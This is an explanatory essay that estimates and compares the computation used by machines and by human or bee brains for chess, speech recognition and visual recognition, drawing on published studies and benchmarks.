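Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. Stockfish saves more computation by cutting short or discarding doubtful lines, and it searches interesting ones more deeply, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a description of the engine for a test of computer speed. It occasionally misses a good move this way, but it can use the saved computation to look further ahead elsewhere.

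Stockfish also became better at judging the positions it examines. Up to version 11, it scored them with rules written by experts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the small neural network that replaced those rules. Stockfish's developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions. The first layer is large, but a chess move changes only a few squares, so the engine can update the previous result instead of recalculating the layer. The remaining layers are tiny. In one version of Stockfish, the first layer passes 3,072 numbers to a layer of 15 units, which takes 3,072 × 15 multiplications and as many additions, or about 92,000 FLOP. The rest of the network brings the total to roughly 1e5 FLOP per position.

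According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, the network halved the engine's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. But *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* found that in very long searches, Stockfish 13 with the network was as strong as the same engine using the old rules and searching 16 times as many positions. Even with each position taking twice as long, the network needed only an eighth of the computing time. It gave no advantage when the engine searched fewer than about 800 positions a move.

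At 1e5 FLOP per position, 100,000 positions take 1e10 FLOP and 10 million take 1e12. Over three minutes, that is about 6e7 and 6e9 FLOP/s, both within reach of a modern phone.

### Playing without looking ahead

A large enough neural network can play well without any search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a network with 270 million parameters, trained to predict how Stockfish would score a move. The training data contained 15 billion such scores from 10 million human games. To play, the network scores every legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on the website Lichess.

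Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that ratings for people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Their program also relied on search in some positions, consulting Stockfish when its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, to avoid drifting between winning plans.

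The network represents each position and move as 79 symbols. Processing each symbol takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so choosing among 30 legal moves takes about 1.3e12 FLOP. Stockfish uses less than that to search 10 million positions, so leaving out the search does not necessarily save computation.

Later networks use much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed around the geometry of the board, so that it can easily relate squares a rook's or bishop's move apart. The network has 191 million parameters and runs once to choose each move, using about 1.5e10 FLOP. (Monroe and colleagues appear to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so this is double their figure.) It was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's network on the same scale. An earlier version, described in *Mastering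 Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), had only 6 million parameters and reached 2105 with about 4e8 FLOP a move.

Neither rating comes from games against people, but *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that a related network, playing without search, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Both networks come from the Leela Chess Zero project, an open-source successor to DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned by playing 44 million games against itself, and the figures here do not include the computation used for that training.

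Other networks are designed to imitate human play, including its mistakes. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicts the move a player of a given rating will make. The version with 79 million parameters was right 57.1% of the time, and the version with 5 million was right 55.4% of the time. *CHSM8* (2026) calls Maia-3 the state of the art in this task. The larger version takes about 1e10 FLOP a move and the smaller one about 6e8, assuming two FLOP per parameter for each of the 64 squares. Copying human choices therefore seems to take no more computation than playing well, although nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect imitation could come, since players don't always choose the same move in the same position.

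### The ratio for one move

DeepMind's network earned its rating in blitz, so its compute should be compared with that of a human playing blitz. If a blitz player has five minutes for 60 moves, a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s uses 5e15 FLOP on each move, about 4,000 times the network's 1.3e12 FLOP. Counting three minutes of thought instead would bring the brain's total to about 2e17 FLOP and the ratio to about 150,000, but that would be unfair to the human player, because even grandmasters make simple mistakes in fast games. Hsu mentions that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a program on a personal computer by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but beat it by 1.5 to 0.5 at the normal pace.

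The table uses three minutes for the engines and five seconds for the searchless networks. The ranges in brackets correspond to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

| Machine | FLOP per move | Ratio, whole brain | Ratio, 1% of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1.4e15 | 130 (1.3 to 13,000) | 1.3 (0.013 to 130) |
| Engine, 10 million positions | 1e12 | 2e5 (2,000 to 2e7) | 2,000 (20 to 2e5) |
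| Stockfish, 100,000 positions | 1e10 | 2e7 (2e5 to 2e9) | 2e5 (2,000 to 2e7) |
| DeepMind's network | 1.3e12 | 4,000 (40 to 4e5) | 40 (0.4 to 4,000) |
| Monroe and colleagues' network | 1.5e10 | 3e5 (3,000 to 3e7) | 3,000 (30 to 3e5) |

The 1% figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how much of the brain chess uses. For Stockfish, the share hardly matters. Its ratio would fall to 1 only if the player used a 20-millionth of the brain, or about 5,000 neurons of average activity. With the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, that number rises to about 500,000 neurons. The advantage of DeepMind's network is less certain, because it disappears if the lowest estimate is right and chess uses only 1% of the brain.

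Deep Blue's ratio is much smaller than Stockfish's, although Kasparov's brain was presumably no more efficient than a champion's today. Better software reduced the computation needed for a move by a factor of 1,400 to 140,000. A small ratio for some other ability might therefore mean only that programmers haven't found an efficient method yet.

### A brain poorly suited to chess

These ratios may be so large because people play chess with brains that evolved for other tasks. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the blocks. It does only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. If brains play chess in a similarly roundabout way, the ratios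 mostly reflect how unsuited brains are to the game. They are then of little use for estimating how much computation a machine would need for seeing or moving, which brains evolved to do.

The difference between strong and weak players supports this explanation. Stockfish can match a good club player by searching 1,000 positions a move, which takes 1e8 FLOP and gives a ratio of 2e9 (2e7 to 2e11). That is a hundred times the ratio for a world champion, though the two players' brains are about the same size. The champion has learned to use more of their brain's power for chess.

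But strong players can't be relying on anything as slow as the Minecraft calculator. Moravec put people's general-purpose calculating speed at less than one instruction a second. That allows fewer than 180 instructions in three minutes, and no known program plays like a champion with so few. Slate Star Codex mentions anecdotal reports that masters see patterns on the board as whole objects, much as other people see a tree in a painting made of dots. If so, they have found a way to use some of the brain's visual machinery for chess. That need not take much computation, since Monroe and colleagues' network uses about as much to choose a move as ResNet-152 uses to label a picture.

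One reply is that many economically valuable tasks are as recent as chess, or more so. Brains did not evolve for bookkeeping, contract law or programming either. If brains are inefficient at these tasks too, machines might do them with far less computation than brains use, and this would affect the economy whether or not the comparison was fair to the brain.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the chess result, but it doesn't justify applying the same ratio to other work. Brains are unsuited to both chess and multiplying large numbers, yet the ratio for multiplication was 6e14, about 30 million times the ratio for Stockfish. Chess also suits machines unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a program can try millions of moves without error, and every game ends in a clear result that a network can learn from. A lawyer negotiating a contract has no exact rules for predicting the other side's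 reply and may not find out for years whether the contract was good.

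## Speech recognition

Every human society uses speech, and children learn to understand it without lessons. So the main objection to the chess comparison, that brains are poorly suited to chess, doesn't apply to speech recognition.

### From sound to text

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into written words. Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI, works in a fairly typical way. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), it starts from a recording with 16,000 samples a second. Every 10 milliseconds, the software measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, which gives 8,000 numbers a second. Two small network layers then merge neighbouring measurements into 50 frames a second.

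The rest of the network consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder refines its description of each frame by comparing it with every other frame in a 30-second window. The decoder then produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the tokens already produced.

Deep Speech 2, which the Chinese company Baidu built in 2015, had no such decoder. At each step its network assigned each character a probability, and a search program looked for a string that fitted these probabilities and resembled ordinary text.

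### The computation for one second of audio

Drexler, in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, put Deep Speech 2 at about 1e9 FLOP per second of speech. The layer sizes that Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) give in *Deep Speech 2* suggest a somewhat higher figure. The Mandarin version that Baidu deployed had five recurrent layers, which combine new input with their own previous output. Each had 2,560 units and so about 13 million weights. With a further layer of 2,560 units and an output for each of about 6,000 characters, the total is some 87 million weights. The network used each weight once per 40-millisecond step, for one multiplication and one addition:

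8.7e7 weights × 2 FLOP × 25 steps per second = about 4e9 FLOP per second of audio

The largest Whisper model has 1.55 billion parameters. Its encoder has 32 layers of about 20 million weights each and processes 1,500 frames per 30-second window, which takes 1.9e12 FLOP. Comparing the frames with one another adds about 4e11. The decoder adds roughly 5e11 if the speaker produces 100 tokens per window. The total is 2.8e12 FLOP per window, or about 1e11 per second of audio. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure, about 3e11 per second without its discount for 16-bit arithmetic.

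Both figures are for a full 30-second window. Whisper pads shorter recordings to that length, as *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) points out, so a five-second recording takes about six times as much computation per second of speech.

Newer recognisers need much less computation. *Moonshine v2* (Kudlur, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of English recognisers for phones and smaller devices. Their encoder compares each frame only with its near neighbours, so it can start while the person is still speaking. In the largest version, about 109 million weights process 50 frames a second, and a decoder with 136 million weights runs once per token. This comes to about 1.2e10 FLOP per second of audio, an eighth of Whisper's figure. That roughly agrees with Kudlur and colleagues' measurements on a laptop, where Whisper Large v3 loaded the processor 11 times as heavily. Phones can typically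 sustain tens or hundreds of billions of operations a second, so they can do this much computation.

Moonshine v2, the smaller model, is also more accurate than Whisper Large v3 in English. Its error rate averaged 6.65% across the eight test sets of the public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), compared with 7.44% for Whisper. The best system in March 2026, Cohere's Transcribe, had 5.42%. Whisper handles 99 languages, though, and Moonshine v2 only English.

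Even smaller models run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen, 2025) reports that the smallest Whisper model used 28 billion FLOP for a 30-second recording and the next size up, Whisper Base, used 72 billion, or about 1e9 and 2.4e9 FLOP per second of audio. After extra training on children's speech, the smallest model got 15.9% of the words wrong in a test of children talking to a science tutor. Whisper Large v3, without that training, got 17.6% wrong.

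### How researchers measured human parity

The usual measure is the word error rate. A scoring program compares the transcript with a reference text and counts the words that are wrong, missing or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Added words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.

Transcripts of read speech are scored against the text that was read aloud. Amodei and colleagues paid two online workers to transcribe each clip and kept the better attempt. On audiobook recordings, the workers had an error rate of 5.8% and Deep Speech 2 had one of 5.3%. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that transcripts of conversation can only be scored against another human transcript, so a "mistake" may just be a disagreement between two listeners.

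Microsoft and IBM tested how well people transcribe the same telephone conversations and reached different conclusions. One part of the test, Switchboard, has strangers discussing a set topic, and the other, CallHome, has friends and relatives chatting. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) added the recordings to the weekly work of a firm that transcribed for Microsoft. One professional typed each recording and a second corrected it. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used IBM's transcribers. Three people selected for their past work listened to the recordings three or four times, and a fourth checked the results.

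| Study and test | Professional transcribers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Microsoft, CallHome | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| IBM, Switchboard | 5.1% (best transcriber) | 5.5% |
| IBM, CallHome | 6.8% (best transcriber) | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers working as they normally do, but IBM's did much worse than a careful transcriber on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which gave machines an advantage they wouldn't have with new speakers.

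Radford and colleagues make this point more broadly. People usually take such tests without having studied similar recordings, while most machines have trained on thousands of them. Recognisers trained on audiobooks matched a person on audiobooks but made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet and tested without training on the tests' own data. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four professional transcription services had error rates only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. Its error rates were still 13.8% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome, although differences in scoring make these figures hard to compare with those in the table.

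### Noise, crowds, accents and rare languages

Background noise used to be a clear weakness of machines. In 2015 Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 21.8% on sentences recorded in places such as buses and cafés, against 11.8% for people. More recent results vary. In *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed English recordings in noise that ranged from somewhat louder than the speech to a tenth of its power. The listeners could replay the recordings and got 85.6% of the words right. Whisper Base got 85.4%, and larger recognisers got 94% to 95%.

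*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. People understood 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while a large recogniser had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. When two people spoke at once, listeners could repeat the target sentence 92% of the time, but the recogniser often mixed the two speakers together. The study had only nine volunteers and took some of its human figures from earlier work, so its noise result is weaker evidence than de Oliveira and colleagues' direct comparison. Its result for overlapping voices is harder to dismiss because de Oliveira and colleagues didn't test them.

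Other evidence suggests that group conversation remains difficult. In Radford and colleagues' tests, Whisper had an error rate of 16.9% on meetings recorded through headsets and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that the best error rates on an office-meeting test are above roughly 20% when the system must also work out who said what.

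Deep Speech 2 transcribed Indian-accented English about as well as the online workers did (22.4% errors against 22.2%), but it did worse with continental European accents (17.6% against 12.8%). *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) cites a later comparison of four systems with human listeners on second-language English in noise. Only the largest Whisper model matched the listeners, and only when the noise was mild.

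Aldholmi's own experiment used Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. In the loudest noise, sighted listeners got 60% of the words right, blind listeners 85% and Whisper 55%. These averages don't fit the paper's breakdown by sentence type, so only their rough order is safe to use. Even so, a machine that equals a typical listener can be far below the best human listeners.

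Accuracy varies even more between languages. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026), the best system had an error rate of 6.5%, Whisper Large v3 had 19.3%, and several others had more than 48%, largely because they did not cover all the languages. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate halved with every sixteenfold increase in the training data for a language. These errors are weak evidence of how much computation the network needs to run, since it does the same arithmetic in every language. A person who has never learned Portuguese can't transcribe it either, so a fair comparison uses a language that the person has learned and the machine was trained on.

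Current recognisers meet the standard of an ordinary transcriber for clear English from one speaker at a time, but probably not for several people talking across a room.

### Estimating the brain's share

Each human ear sends its output to the brain along roughly 30,000 nerve fibres. If all 60,000 fibres from both ears fire 100 times a second, they deliver 6 million spikes per second. Even if each spike reaches 100 synapses, and each synapse needs 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, this stage takes only 6e8 to 6e10 FLOP/s.

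Most of the work comes later. The auditory cortex, the part of the cortex that specialises in sound, has on the order of 100 million neurons, though the number depends on where one draws its borders. With the mechanistic method's usual allowances for synapses, firing rates and FLOP per spike, this gives:

1e8 neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s

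The middle of this range is 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate for the whole brain. Drexler reached the same fraction by judging that the cortex relevant to hearing and language makes up more than 1% of the brain, and supposing that a task like Deep Speech 2's would need a tenth of that cortex. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the neuron count includes neurons for tasks that transcription doesn't need, such as locating sounds and following music, but leaves out the language areas.

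Only Drexler's share is useful here, since a ratio based on his estimate for the whole brain would be circular.

The table shows the compute ratio for one second of speech if the task uses a thousandth of the brain, and if it uses a tenth of that share or ten times that share. The brackets again cover the plausible range for the whole brain's compute.

| Machine | FLOP per second of audio | Ratio, 0.01% of the brain | Ratio, 0.1% of the brain | Ratio, 1% of the brain |
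|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | 4e9 | 25 (0.25 to 2,500) | 250 (2.5 to 25,000) | 2,500 (25 to 2.5e5) |
| Whisper Large | 1e11 | 1 (0.01 to 100) | 10 (0.1 to 1,000) | 100 (1 to 10,000) |
| Moonshine v2, largest | 1.2e10 | 8 (0.08 to 800) | 80 (0.8 to 8,000) | 800 (8 to 80,000) |
| Whisper Base | 2.4e9 | 40 (0.4 to 4,000) | 400 (4 to 40,000) | 4,000 (40 to 4e5) |

Moonshine v2 is the best guide to English transcription because it is more accurate than Whisper Large and uses less computation. By the central estimate, the brain uses 80 times as much computation as Moonshine v2 for speech recognition. That ratio would fall to 8 if speech recognition used only 0.01% of the brain, and the model's advantage disappears at the lowest estimate of the brain's computation. The evidence for a gap is much weaker than in chess, where an engine searching 10 million positions had a ratio of 2,000 even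 if chess used only 1% of the brain.

The table assumes that a person hears each second of speech once, but IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 seconds on each second of audio, not including time spent checking the transcripts. Counting all 12 to 14 seconds would multiply the ratio by more than ten at the transcribers' level of accuracy. But they presumably spent much of that time typing, and people in conversation can understand speech after hearing it once.

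### Transcribing and understanding

People use the meaning of a sentence to fill in words they missed, so some of the computation behind understanding also helps with transcription. Recognisers have a limited version of this ability. When Amodei and colleagues gave one of their networks a table of common word sequences, its error rate fell from 14.9% to 9.5%. Whisper's training sometimes included the preceding text, in the hope that the model would learn to use it to interpret unclear audio.

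This knowledge of likely text can also cause errors. De Oliveira and colleagues note that Whisper sometimes writes words nobody said. In their tests it could also get stuck repeating a phrase, which a listener who understood the conversation would be unlikely to write down. In one case it made over 20 errors for every word in the reference transcript.

Counting understanding as part of the human task makes a share of 1% or more easier to defend, which raises the ratio. But the machine should then have to understand the speech too. Mistral's Voxtral Small joins a version of Whisper's encoder to a language model and has 24 billion parameters. At four tokens a second, writing the text alone takes about 2e11 FLOP per second of audio, so its ratio at a 1% share is at most about 50 (0.5 to 5,000). Its error rate in Srivastav and colleagues' English ranking was 6.62%, almost exactly the same as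 that of the largest Moonshine v2, which has a hundredth of the parameters. The extra parameters may help a machine answer questions about a recording, but they hardly affect how accurately it transcribes the words.

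## Vision in bees and people

The compute ratio for speech depended heavily on a guess about how much of the human brain takes part. Honeybees allow a smaller and better-defined comparison, because a bee's brain has only about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Eleni Shor's bee study uses a visual task that experimenters had already given to both bees and machines.

### Bees in a maze

In 2004 Shaowu Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees to fly through a maze with three chambers. A bee passed a sample picture at the entrance and then saw four more on the far wall, each with a tube in the middle. Only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The four pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, one of them was identical to the sample. The researchers kept changing the sample and shuffling the positions of the four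 pictures so that the bees couldn't find the sugar water by remembering where it had been.

After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the picture identical to the sample 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then kept the familiar samples but put up four new pictures, only one of which was in the same category as the sample. Ten bees made about 800 visits in these tests and again chose correctly about 60% of the time. When all the pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they weren't following the smell of the reward.

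Shor found it impressive that the bees sorted by category even though their training had rewarded only exact matches. The bees' modest accuracy may reflect their eyesight more than their learning. Shor estimates that each picture filled only about 20 by 20 pixels of a bee's view, and the bees were no better at finding identical pictures than similar ones.

Shor compared the bees with a network that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It receives one labelled example from each of five categories and then labels new pictures. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, it was right 72.8% of the time. Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing among four, and Shor calculated that the bees' 60% would correspond to about 55% with five. The network did better, though the maze's two kinds of flower looked very alike, which may have made the bees' task harder. Other networks reached about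 90% on the same test, but Shor picked the least accurate one on the list because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

### The computation for one picture

Shor estimated the network's computation by scaling down a similar one, ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and uses about 5e8 FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee's network has 12 layers:

5e8 FLOP × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² = about 3e7 FLOP per picture

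Shor's own result is 2e7, because the published formula has 122 where the text has 112. The difference is too small to matter.

For the bee, Shor took Carlsmith's allowances for human neurons and assumed that bee neurons need the same. At 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, a billion synapses take 3e9 FLOP/s. Deciding when a million neurons fire takes another 1e10, at 10,000 FLOP/s each. A third of the total is about 4e9 FLOP/s, and Shor assumed that the bee needed five seconds:

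4e9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2e10 FLOP per picture

With Shor's figure of 2e7 for the network, the compute ratio is 1,000. If the estimate for a bee's brain is as uncertain as the one for a person's, which could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000.

Five seconds is probably too long for a bee's choice. Zhang and colleagues did not time the choices, and Shor inferred from their schedule that a whole visit took less than 30 seconds. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) filmed 20 bees choosing between coloured discs that had earlier offered either sugar or bitter quinine. Each bee hovered facing a disc before deciding. According to Macquarie University's *Bees make decisions better and faster than we do* (2023), bees that were confident of food landed after an average of 0.6 seconds,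 and unsure bees took 1.4 seconds. The bees in the maze may have needed longer, because kinds of flower are harder to tell apart than colours. But if they took half a second, the bee's computation would fall to 2e9 FLOP and the ratio to 100 (1 to 10,000).

Shor's estimate for the network also needs correcting, by an even larger factor. Shor scaled by depth and picture size, without accounting for how many features each layer computes or how early the network shrinks the picture. ResNet-18 shrinks its picture to a quarter of the original width before most of its layers. Lee's network runs its first three layers at full width, and its four groups of three layers compute 64, 160, 320 and 640 features. Adding up the multiplications and additions layer by layer gives about 1e9 FLOP per picture, roughly 50 times Shor's figure. Shor acknowledged that a direct count would probably be more accurate.

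| Estimate | Bee, FLOP | Network, FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's original | 2e10 | 2e7 | 1,000 (10 to 1e5) |
| Half a second per choice | 2e9 | 2e7 | 100 (1 to 10,000) |
| Five seconds, layers counted directly | 2e10 | 1e9 | 20 (0.2 to 2,000) |
| Half a second, layers counted directly | 2e9 | 1e9 | 2 (0.02 to 200) |

The share of the brain to count is also uncertain. Shor's third consists of the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures important for learning. They receive visual signals that the optic lobes have already processed, so a fair count should probably include some of the optic lobes. MaBouDi and colleagues describe even a simple choice of flower as an activity of the whole brain, and counting the whole brain would triple the ratio. But Carlsmith guesses that only 0.3% to 10% of the human visual cortex is used to recognise images. Applying those percentages to the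 bee's mushroom bodies would divide the ratio by 10 to 300.

A commenter on Shor's post also pointed out that engineers can cut a network's computation by a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy, by storing its numbers less precisely or skipping connections close to zero. Rohin Shah's objection that the machine is more specialised than the bee still applies. The bee study is therefore weak evidence for a gap, much weaker than the original ratio of 1,000 suggests.

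### An image classifier and the visual cortex

For people, the obvious test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The usual version has 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, and a program scores a point if the right label is among its first five guesses. EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to use little computation, gets about 95% right, which Carlsmith calls roughly human-level. It uses 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so EfficientNet-B2 would need 1e10 FLOP/s to match them.

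People take much longer than a tenth of a second to label an ImageNet photograph, presumably because they have to search an unfamiliar list of categories. Counting all of that time would bias the comparison in the machine's favour, as counting a typist's time would in speech recognition.

Carlsmith compared the classifier with the primary visual cortex (V1) and with the visual cortex as a whole. V1 has perhaps 3e8 to 3e9 neurons, or 0.3% to 3% of the brain's total, and the whole visual cortex has roughly 1e9 to 1e10, or 1% to 10%. Only part of what these regions do resembles labelling a picture, so he considered shares from 1% of V1 to 10% of the whole visual cortex. He then applied his multipliers of 10, 100 and 1,000 for fully human-level recognition.

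His middle case assumes a share of 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a machine that needs 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2:

1e10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.01% to 0.1%) = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain

The low case, with 10% of the visual cortex and a factor of 10, gives 1e13 to 1e14. The high case, with 1% of V1 and a factor of 1,000, gives 3e16 to 3e17. Carlsmith considers these figures very tentative, but he says only extreme adjustments to the classifier would push the result far above 1e17, which weakly suggests that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

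These are functional estimates, so we can't use them to judge whether the classifier is more computationally efficient than the brain. That comparison requires applying the same shares to the mechanistic estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. The table gives the compute ratio for EfficientNet-B2 and for a machine that uses 100 times as much computation.

| Share of the brain at work | Brain, FLOP/s | Ratio, EfficientNet-B2 | Ratio, machine 100 times as large |
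|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of V1 | 3e10 to 3e11 | 3 to 30 (0.03 to 3,000) | 0.03 to 0.3 (0.0003 to 30) |
| 1% of the visual cortex | 1e11 to 1e12 | 10 to 100 (0.1 to 10,000) | 0.1 to 1 (0.001 to 100) |
| 10% of the visual cortex | 1e12 to 1e13 | 100 to 1,000 (1 to 1e5) | 1 to 10 (0.01 to 1,000) |

In the middle row, the classifier uses 10 to 100 times less computation than the brain, if 95% on ImageNet counts as matching human vision. If matching human vision takes 100 times as much computation as the classifier uses, AI would need at least as much as the brain.

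### Finding, outlining and judging distance

A label for a whole picture leaves out most of what people use their eyes for. They also see where things are, where one object ends and the next begins, how far away each object is and how it moves. Machines can do all of this, but it takes more computation than labelling the picture.

EfficientDet-D7, an object detector from the same line of work as EfficientNet, draws a box around each object it finds. As Carlsmith points out, it uses 3e11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. A simple tracker can run a detector on every frame of a video and link the boxes from one frame to the next, and the linking adds little computation. Outlining objects exactly takes more computation. The largest version of Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, has about 630 million parameters in its main network and divides a picture into 4,096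 patches. At two FLOP per parameter for each patch, it uses about 5e12 FLOP per picture. The large version of Depth Anything V2, a 2024 model that estimates distances from a single photograph, has about 335 million parameters and 1,369 patches, and uses about 1e12 FLOP.

Running all three models on ten pictures a second would take roughly 6e13 FLOP/s. A reasonable comparison is the entire visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and so performs 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s by the central estimate. That is about 0.2 to 2 times as much computation as the models use (0.002 to 200), so neither has a clear advantage.

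Engineers could do the same work with less computation. The three models each analyse the picture from scratch, though they could share their early layers, since edges and textures are useful for all three tasks. The smallest Depth Anything V2 has about 25 million parameters, needs less than a tenth of the large version's computation, and is somewhat less accurate. But the visual cortex also does things these models can't, such as recognising a friend's face or following someone's gaze.

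### Altered and unfamiliar pictures

A classifier can score well on ImageNet and still fail on photographs that people find just as easy. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that show everyday objects without the typical backgrounds and viewpoints that a network can learn to rely on. When Andrei Barbu and colleagues tested object recognition software on it in 2019, performance fell by 40 to 45% compared with other tests. A year later, a larger classifier called BiT-L reached 80% on ObjectNet when an answer counted as correct if any of its five best guesses was right. BiT-L used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, and Carlsmith took his middle factor of 100 from that ratio.

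Tiny changes that a person wouldn't care about can make a classifier label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers can search for such changes because they have full access to the network, which they don't have with a brain. Whether people are vulnerable in a similar way was still an open question when Carlsmith wrote in 2020.

Machines had an advantage under some conditions. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures for a fifth of a second. The networks were over five percentage points more accurate on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones. ImageNet's 1,000 categories also favour machines, while people know perhaps 5,000 faces and 10,000 or more kinds of object, along with individual things such as a particular mug. Carlsmith thought the human advantages were more impressive overall.

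Later models learned from far more varied pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, and it can sort pictures into categories that nobody chose in advance. Jacob Cannell, who forecasts AI progress by comparing machines' training with animals' lifetimes, ranked a large version of CLIP somewhere between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. He argued that classification uses around 10% of the neurons involved in vision, and that machines' progress on other visual tasks has followed their progress on classification.

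Cannell's ranking is a judgement, since nobody has given CLIP and an owl monkey the same broad set of tests. Even if it is right, it doesn't imply a large gap in computation. He estimates that training CLIP took about 1e21 operations, and that an owl monkey's visual cortex performs about the same number while the animal learns. Once trained, this version of CLIP uses roughly 4e11 FLOP per picture, or 4e12 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The whole human visual cortex uses 2.5 to 25 times as much by the central estimate, with a wider range of 0.025 to 2,500 times, and Cannell ranks CLIP below it in ability.

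### Easy questions that models get wrong

By late 2026 the strongest vision systems were general models that use words to answer questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. Only some of the questions involve pictures. In one of these, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

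The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and longer reasoning reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors on text or symbols.

The exam is weak evidence of how often machines misread ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. Still, a person who has counted a few mugs correctly rarely miscounts them a minute later, and a system that makes this mistake hasn't fully matched human vision.

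The difference is much larger for questions that require an inference from a scene. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, and 6.6% when it wasn't shown the pictures. The researchers had removed questions that tested eyesight alone, but they still traced 53% of the models' failures to perception, such as missing a decisive detail or misidentifying a person.

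The selection of questions favoured people. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answer, and only 15% of the original questions were kept, so the test contains few questions that people find ambiguous. But that hardly explains a difference of almost 40 points, and people still scored 85.7% on the questions they felt unsure about.

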